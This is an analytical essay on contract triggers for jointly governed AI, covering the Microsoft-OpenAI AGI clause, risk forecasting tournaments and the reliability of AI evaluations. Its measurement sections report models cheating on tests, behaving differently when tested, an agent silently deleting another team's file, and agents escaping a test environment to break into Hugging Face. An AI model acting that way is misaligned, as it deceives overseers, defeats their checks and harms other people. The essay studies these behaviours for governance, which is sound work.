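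The October 2025 agreement contained two further conditions based on technology. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Engineers can estimate the computing power used in training far more easily than they can identify AGI, but a model trained more efficiently could become very capable without reaching the limit. The agreement also allowed OpenAI to release models with downloadable weights if they met "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish these criteria, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were any clearer than the definition of AGI.

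### Did the clause protect the public?

Microsoft and OpenAI both had commercial reasons to care about the clause, but its original purpose was wider. The Decoder describes it as a way to keep world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* describes it as a safeguard against concentrating power in Microsoft, and *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* as a way to prevent commercial abuse of new AI capabilities.

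A fixed end date for Microsoft's licence protects the public only if AGI arrives after that date. If OpenAI develops AGI in 2028, a licence that lasts through 2032 gives Microsoft about four years of access to it. If OpenAI develops AGI in 2035, the licence will already have ended. A trigger based on capability takes effect when the danger appears, and does not restrict ordinary business before then.

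The profit test served this purpose badly. A system could be dangerous, or give its owner great political power, without being able to earn $100 billion. Microsoft also had a say over the method, though it was the company the clause was supposed to restrain.

The public would also have depended on OpenAI's nonprofit board, and November 2023 showed how weak the board's position was. The board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which learned 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Many employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary that could hire them, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman returned within days, under a largely new board. Messages in the court exhibits show Nadella and his colleagues rejecting some of the candidates for the board, although Microsoft had no seat on it and no formal right to choose its members.

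Directors who declared AGI against Microsoft's wishes would have faced much the same pressure. Even if they had won the legal argument, the engineers who knew how to build and run the system could have left.

Cutting off Microsoft would also have left the technology with OpenAI, a large organisation with interests of its own. This mattered less while a nonprofit controlled the company and capped its investors' returns, although Microsoft's finance chief said in 2019 that the cap was too high to constrain them much. After the conversion in October 2025, the nonprofit was a minority shareholder, so a declaration of AGI would have moved money and exclusive rights from one large company to another.

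The April 2026 terms spread the technology in one respect, since more cloud companies can now sell access to OpenAI's models. But buying access gives customers no say in how OpenAI develops them. If OpenAI reaches AGI before the end of 2032, Microsoft will keep its licence. In October 2025 the companies had promised that Microsoft's use of models after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails". They did not define these, and they did not repeat the promise in April.

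## Can a trigger settle a disagreement about catastrophic risk?

Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about what AI could do, and with a clearer definition of AGI they could eventually have found out who was right. A disagreement about catastrophic risk is harder to settle by contract. Suppose two organisations own an AI system. The cautious owner thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the confident owner puts the chance at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe gives neither owner much reason to change its mind, and if one does happen, compensation may be impossible to collect.

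### Paying for a catastrophe

The owners could try insurance. The cautious owner would pay the confident one $1 million a year, and the confident owner would pay out $100 million if the system caused a catastrophe. Both should be keen, because the cautious owner puts the expected payout at $10 million a year and the confident owner puts it at $100,000.

But the promise is worth nothing if the catastrophe is human extinction. After a lesser catastrophe, the confident owner may be bankrupt, the courts may have closed, and money may not buy much. If the cautious owner sees only a 5% chance that it could collect the $100 million and use it, the promise is worth $500,000 a year, half of what it costs.

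Even if the courts survive a disaster, the company that caused it may be unable to pay for the damage. A company worth $500 billion that does $10 trillion of damage can compensate its victims for at most 5% of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

Reversing the payments solves the problem of collection, because the debt then falls due only if banks and courts still exist. The confident owner could pay $1 million now and get back $1.5 million in five years if there has been no catastrophe. The cautious owner sees a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of having to repay, so, ignoring interest, it expects to repay about $886,000, while the confident owner expects to receive about $1.49 million. But this is a pure bet, like the side bet on a drug's approval, and it gives the cautious owner some cash without making the system any safer.

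### Five quiet years

The owners could stake influence over the system instead of money. Under priority shifting, the rule that Critch and Russell derived, a shared system gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs better predicted what it has observed. Suppose the owners start with equal weights and five years pass without a catastrophe. The cautious owner thought this 59% likely, and the confident owner thought it 99.5% likely (0.999⁵). The cautious owner's share of the weight is now:

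0.590 ÷ (0.590 + 0.995) = 0.372, or about 37%

The cautious owner itself expected five quiet years to be likelier than not, and it has still lost a quarter of its influence. The same formula gives its weight in other cases:

| What has happened | Cautious owner's weight |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| 5 quiet years | 37% |
| 10 quiet years | 26% |
| 20 quiet years | 11% |
| A catastrophe in the first year | 99% |
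| A catastrophe in the sixth year | 98% |

The 37% is a fair reading of the evidence, because an outsider who began undecided between the two owners would now think there was a 37% chance that the cautious one was right. But that outsider would also put the risk of a catastrophe in the sixth year at almost 4% (0.372 × 10% + 0.628 × 0.1%), which is still alarming. The cautious owner has lost influence while the danger may lie ahead, and would regain that influence only after a catastrophe, when there might be nothing left to decide.

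The cautious owner expects its weight to rise from 50% to about 62% on average over the five years. But nearly two thirds of that average comes from cases in which the catastrophe has already happened. If it counts only the cases in which control is still useful, it expects 0.59 × 37%, or 22%, compared with 30% if the weights had stayed equal.

A quiet year is evidence only if the system was doing what the owners disagree about. If they keep it switched off, both expect a quiet year, so the weights do not change. The weights also stay the same if the cautious owner fears only models that do not exist yet and said so at the start. If it instead carelessly states a 10% risk for every year, it will lose weight during years that it never thought dangerous.

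### Should the cautious owner sign?

There is a reasonable case for signing. An owner that fears a catastrophe could happen in any year may never get to use influence promised for later, so it should want influence early.

Suppose an agreement runs for ten years, the danger does not depend on who is in charge, and control is worthless after the catastrophe. If the owners share control equally, the cautious one expects the equivalent of 3.3 useful years in charge and the confident one expects 5.0. By their own beliefs, both do better if the cautious owner has full control for the first four years and the confident owner has it for the remaining six. The cautious owner then expects 3.4 useful years and the confident owner expects 6.0.

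This works for an owner that values every year of control equally. A cautious owner probably wants control mainly to prevent a catastrophe, and if each new model is more capable than the last, the later years may matter most. Suppose a year of control in the last six is worth three times as much to it as a year in the first four. Sharing control equally is worth 6.3 to the cautious owner and taking the first four years is worth only 3.4, so it should refuse.

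The cautious owner could ask for a larger share of the weight at the start. To have half the weight after five quiet years, it would need to begin with about 63%. It may also need less weight than it seems, because the system multiplies each owner's weight by what that owner expects to gain or lose. Suppose each owner gains 1 unit from a year of running the system and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The cautious owner expects to lose 9 units (1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9), while the confident owner expects to gain 0.9. The system would stay off unless the cautious owner's weight fell below about 9%. However, the confident owner would notice this during the negotiations and would not consider the starting weights equal in any useful sense.

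The cautious owner would ideally have control only if the system is dangerous. The confident owner should agree to this for little in return, since it thinks danger is unlikely. But neither can tell whether the system is dangerous until it may be too late. So any veto they can write will also apply to a harmless system, and the confident owner will lose revenue whenever the cautious owner uses the veto.

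If the confident owner would respond to a refusal by building a similar system alone, the cautious owner is better off with 37% of the influence than with none. But if the cautious owner can block the project, or can get a veto that does not shrink, it has little reason to accept equal starting weights and priority shifting.

### Looking for earlier signs

The owners would do better with a sign that appears before the harm, such as a model copying itself to another computer, if they could agree on what it meant. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such signs with people who disagree about AI almost as sharply as the two owners do.

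A 2022 tournament brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither materially changed the other's views.

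*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller and more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the other's view. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

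The median sceptic began at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but of the six who lowered their forecasts, three said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each side could describe the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. They also differed little about AI's capabilities. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would surpass people's mental abilities in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

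The study was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so we can infer little about experts in general from its medians. But the participants resemble two organisations that need a contract, since both are small groups that disagree.

### The best question they found

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds by 2030. They turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person's answers implied a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

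The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By the end of 2030, would METR or a similar group conclude that the best models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

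| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that testers would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Averaging over both answers, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%.

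If the two owners resembled Blake and Yael and used this question as a trigger, they would disagree more after it fired. They would move closer only if the testers found nothing, and they could not be sure of that until the end of 2030. Most sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. If testers found the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding.

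The sceptics could not have expected any single question to change their estimates much. Someone who expects their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. A sceptic who now puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Other questions would have widened the gap. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Apart from that, each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Two owners who wanted a panel of experts to judge the danger might therefore disagree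 about who should sit on it.

In both groups, the typical member would not revise their estimate in response to some popular indicators, such as US economic growth of at least 4% a year or a government requirement that companies test models before release.

Participants were also unsure how they would react to a disaster. The researchers asked twice about a pair of AI accidents, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe after such accidents was 37% when it had about ten minutes to answer and 17% when it had about an hour. The second estimate was lower than the group's estimate if the accidents had not happened, perhaps because participants had thought more about how governments would respond. Owners who write a trigger have to decide in advance what an accident should change, and if they hurry, they could decide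 the opposite of what they would after careful thought.

People who disagree about science sometimes change their minds after working together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. But scientists can often get an experimental result in a few months.

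### What has happened since

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its first tournament. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI models on three other tests. Specialists had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

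Under priority shifting, these four results would have moved the weights a long way towards the specialists. If the results were independent, a system that began with equal weights would now favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. The proper ratio would be smaller, because fast progress raises all the scores together. Yet the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and people's views of long-term risk, so it would be a mistake to give the specialists control over safety just because they had predicted mathematics scores better.

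The choice of observations therefore matters a great deal. Quiet years favour the confident owner, while surprising progress would have favoured the more worried specialists. Each owner could try to fill the contract with questions it expects to do well on.

One of the 2023 questions asked whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous problems in mathematics by 2030. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a regular survey run by the institute, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping with a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. (The 2023 question covered these problems among others.)

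Neither group expected its view of the danger to change much, whether or not AI solved one of the problems. In 2023 the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant expected to put it at 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it did not.

Another question, whether an AI system would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030, is close to an answer. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

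Owners who cannot agree on a panel might therefore ask an AI system to estimate the danger. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a public dashboard of such estimates that the institute launched in September. But a trigger needs a conditional forecast, such as how much more likely a catastrophe would be if a model passed a certain test. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges. Nobody can check a system's record on existential catastrophes, and the owners may have built the system themselves.

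Rapid progress also makes thresholds go out of date. In a survey that the institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) recounts that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. A contract with a three-hour threshold, meant to fire around December, would have fired before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same tendency to underestimate progress over 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

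A trigger can also fail because of its wording. In its next survey, the institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's report, explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. An owner who had bargained for a veto with a trigger worded like the survey question might not have received it, much as Auris's shareholders lost a payment because their contract named the wrong route to approval.

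### Disagreements that would remain

The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Both groups think such a disaster is likely, so a trigger based on it would not show which group understood the risk of extinction better. But the trigger could still be useful to the two owners, who would probably both survive the disaster and could agree beforehand that it would lead to an outside investigation or a pause.

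Owners can also agree that a sign is bad and still disagree widely about the risk. In the survey, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose both owners accept that rapid progress multiplies the risk by five. An owner who started at 2% would go to 10%, and one who started at 0.02% would go to 0.1%, so the first estimate would still be a hundred times the second.

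A trigger works best on a question about whether a system will do a particular thing by a particular date. Answering that question doesn't settle how much harm the ability would cause or whether a delay would be worthwhile. For example, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist thought that if AI met certain standards, such as matching expert teams on a virology problem-solving test, the annual chance of people causing an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

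Suppose the two owners have the first model to pass that test, and both accept these figures. They also agree that releasing it now instead of in a year would save 2,000 lives through faster medical research. One owner expects such an epidemic to kill 150,000 people, so it counts the extra 1.2 percentage points of risk as 1,800 expected deaths and concludes that releasing the model would save lives on balance. The other expects a million deaths, which raises the figure to 12,000, so it wants to wait. They disagree about a fact, but they would need to see several epidemics to settle it.

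They might disagree even if both expected 150,000 deaths. One owner might simply compare 1,800 with 2,000 and release the model. The other might think that a small chance of a huge epidemic is worse than a slightly larger number of ordinary deaths, or that a company has no right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. The virology test can determine when they have to decide, but they will have to bargain over what to do.

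## Can the measurements behind an AI trigger be trusted?

If the two owners agree to decide on a release as soon as their model passes the virology test, they still need to know whether it really passed. An accountant can check the figures for most earnouts, and a regulator announces the decision on a new drug. Tests of AI systems are much newer, the developer often runs them, and the model may affect the result in ways neither owner intends.

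### Six possible metrics

| Metric | Who produces it | Who gains from moving it | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The developer or a public leaderboard | A developer seeking customers, or a partner that gains rights if the model does well | Within months, as models improve and answers leak |
| Test for dangerous capability | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | A developer that would face restrictions after a high score | Within months |
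| Computing power used in training | The developer and its cloud supplier | A developer that wants to stay under a limit | Within a year or two, as training becomes more efficient |
| Revenue | Accountants and auditors | Whichever partner's rights depend on it | Slowly |
| Reported incidents | Users, journalists and the developer | The developer wants few reports, and a worried partner may want many | As soon as the number of users changes |
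| An expert panel's judgment | Experts the partners choose | Whoever picks the members or supplies their evidence | Slowly, because a panel can consider new evidence |

Whether a developer is tempted to inflate or understate a result depends on the contract. OpenAI would have gained from a high result under the AGI clause, while a developer whose partner can veto dangerous models would gain from a low one.

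Revenue is the easiest of these to check, although managers can shift it between years. But it is a poor measure of danger, as was the profit test in the AGI clause.

Computing power is fairly easy to check too, especially for a partner that supplies the computers. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which this efficiency triples in a year. If that continued for two years, a model trained just under a fixed limit would be as capable as one that today takes nine times that much computing power.

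A count of incidents depends on how many people use a system and whether they report problems. The website behind Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has published 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model sorted them into categories, and only 121 are rated "severe". A trigger set at fifty incidents a year might fire only because more people had started using the system. If the system were used only inside the company that developed it, that company might be the only source of reports.

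### Reporting only the best score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the organisers let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which is equivalent to winning about 64% of comparisons instead of half. The researchers also tested this on the real leaderboard and found that entering several versions could raise a developer's ranking even when the versions were identical.

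A developer could exploit the same effect under a contract without falsifying any scores. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer can run the test ten times and report the best attempt, the chance of a pass rises to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer that wanted the model to fail could report the worst attempt instead.

The study also found that closed models appeared in more comparisons than open ones, so their developers learned more about what the Arena's voters liked and could tune their models to it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how well answers persuade typical users, not how well a model performs long and consequential tasks. Partners who wanted to know whether a model could safely run a laboratory would learn little from its ranking.

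### Models that cheat

A model can also pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can inflate scores. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. If a contract had transferred control at a pass rate of 40%, the average model would have met the trigger by cheating.

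Stricter instructions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Earlier audits had found much less cheating; NIST, for example, had found it in 0.3% of its records from a similar benchmark. Newer models, different tasks and closer checking could all have contributed to the difference.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating on its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models did not consistently cheat more. Asking the models about their behaviour was an unreliable check, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

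Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, is an independent alternative. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
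|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

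These rates are a good reason to examine the record of a test before accepting the score, but partners could not use them to correct the score. Gray Swan counts attempts to fool the scoring system, but it also counts reckless shortcuts such as deleting a colleague's file, which would not help a model pass a virology test. The rates are also averages across scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but 20% would be the relevant figure if the contract's test resembled that one scenario. The three Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a good result for one model gives little assurance about the same developer's next model.

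The rate of cheating also depends on what an agent sees its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. Partners who tested a single agent could therefore badly underestimate how often a team of agents would cheat.

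### When the system affects its own result

Managers can manipulate a company's EBITDA, but an AI system may itself influence the measurement of its abilities. It can cheat on a test, which makes it look more capable than it is. It can also behave differently when tested, which may make it look less capable or better behaved than it is.

A model could distort its own test without either partner wanting it to or knowing that it had. The protections in a company sale mostly work by changing or revealing people's motives, for example by paying the seller in the buyer's shares or by letting a court read the buyer's messages. If the model caused the distortion, the developer's messages might be innocent. The partner that lost out would then have trouble showing bad faith, and might never find out that the result was wrong.

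Anthropic accepts that it cannot guarantee the safety of a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. This review may catch mistakes, but it is not independent. Anthropic warns in its policy that as AI systems do more of the research behind such assessments, analysts will have to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

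Once testers have ruled out cheating, a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one. A model that designs a working virus-detection kit without help has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded outside the test. This matters most if a low score would lift a restriction.

Testing can even cause the kind of harm the partners hope to prevent. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

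### Is 1.97 less than two?

A numerical threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic considers its threshold for the automation of research met if AI could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if automation plausibly explains much of an actual or expected doubling in the rate at which AI's capabilities improve, meaning two years' progress in one.

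In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, and that METR calculated that one of the indicators in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

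METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it was about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

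On November 9, Anthropic published a document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

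If a partner's veto had depended on this threshold, that partner could reasonably have claimed the veto in August, and Anthropic could reasonably have refused it until November. An expert panel might not have settled the dispute sooner, since METR had far more access than most outsiders get and still found several plausible interpretations of much of the evidence. Such disputes may become more common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

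### Thresholds that developers have rewritten

Instead of writing a trigger, partners could borrow one from the developer's own safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that if a company said it would be unsafe to train a model with a certain ability before certain protections were in place, it would have a strong reason to get them ready in time.

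The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. It separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought the whole industry should take, and stopped promising to take the latter on its own. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

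Anthropic had issued four more versions by July, two of which changed the threshold for automated research. Under the current wording, from July, AI could make research dramatically faster than it would be without AI and still not meet the threshold, as long as something else was slowing overall progress. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway acceleration. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission.

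OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and announced that it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The pause suggests that the threshold influenced OpenAI even when following it meant delaying its own training. But a partner whose rights depended on the same threshold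 would have seen OpenAI both judge whether its own model had reached it and start rewriting the framework within two weeks.

Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and the latest raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement overall, but says it still relies on the company's internal judgment.

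These frameworks are voluntary policies, and the developers always reserved the right to change them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it would not follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A contract cannot bind a developer through a threshold that the developer can rewrite. If a partner gained a veto when a model reached "the developer's Critical level", the developer could raise the level to prevent the veto from taking effect. The contract could fix the wording at signing, but the partners might then be stuck with a definition that the developer later found unworkable.

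### Reasons for optimism

Outside testers can already challenge a developer's account. METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and published its disagreement about the threshold. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to older terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it did not remove anything. A partner with control rights would be in a stronger position than METR to insist that a tester see and use the confidential evidence.

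Testers can also catch much of the cheating. AISI's staff read its test records before publishing results, and to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the published results. None of the agents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all. AISI warns that detection may become harder as models improve.

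Using several metrics reduces the effect of one bad measurement. Suppose three tests each have a 20% chance of giving the wrong result, and the trigger uses the result that at least two of them share. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 10%. But if the answers to all three have leaked, or the model behaves differently whenever it is tested, the tests could all be wrong together and the chance could stay at 20%. Partners would therefore do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a capability test, an outside tester's judgment and the record of incidents, than to add more benchmarks of the same type.

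OpenAI has proposed industry-wide thresholds, which no single developer could easily rewrite. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it suggests judging progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It has not suggested specific values for the thresholds. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a model would score too well on text it had seen in training, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the text.

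The same reasoning favours choosing a test after signing. A developer cannot train a model on questions that nobody has written yet, and the model cannot look up the answers. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for a similar reason. Choosing the test later also keeps it up to date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them.

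The partners would have to sign without knowing exactly how hard the test would be, and whoever wrote it would have considerable power over the result. But Delaware judges have been more willing to review whether someone used discretion honestly than to replace an approval route that was named in a contract and later closed. So a partner that suspected a tester of bias might have a better chance in court than one whose contract named an obsolete benchmark.

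## Which terms would suit a jointly governed AI system?

An earnout changes how much a buyer pays, but partners in an AI system would often want a trigger that changes who makes the decisions. Economists argued for such triggers in the early 1990s, and venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, write them into their contracts.

### Why control might depend on results

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, considered a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur with a project but no money. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also values other things, such as being in charge. Their contract cannot cover every decision they will face, so it has to specify who will decide.

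Suppose that after a year someone must choose whether to keep the company or sell it. The investor gets all the money, and the founder values staying in charge at $5 million:

| Business | Choice | Investor gets | Founder gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | $9m | $5m | $14m |
| Good | Sell | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Bad | Keep | $2m | $5m | $7m |
| Bad | Sell | $8m | $0 | $8m |

Together, the founder and the investor do better if the company is kept when business is good and sold when business is bad. An investor in control would always sell. When business was good, the founder would have to offer at least $1 million to change the investor's mind, but the founder has no money. A founder in control would keep the company unless the investor paid at least $5 million for an agreement to sell. When business was bad, the investor would pay, but would be left with at most $3 million.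 If good and bad business are equally likely, the investor expects at most $6 million and will not put up the $8 million the company needs to start.

If the founder instead keeps control only when business is good, the investor expects $8.5 million and the company makes the better choice either way.

Contingent control does not work in every case. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002), a comment on Aghion and Bolton's paper of the same title, shows that their main result about contingent control needs an additional condition. In a later model by Yerramilli (2011), the best arrangement is either for the investor to have control throughout or for the manager to keep it only if early results are good.

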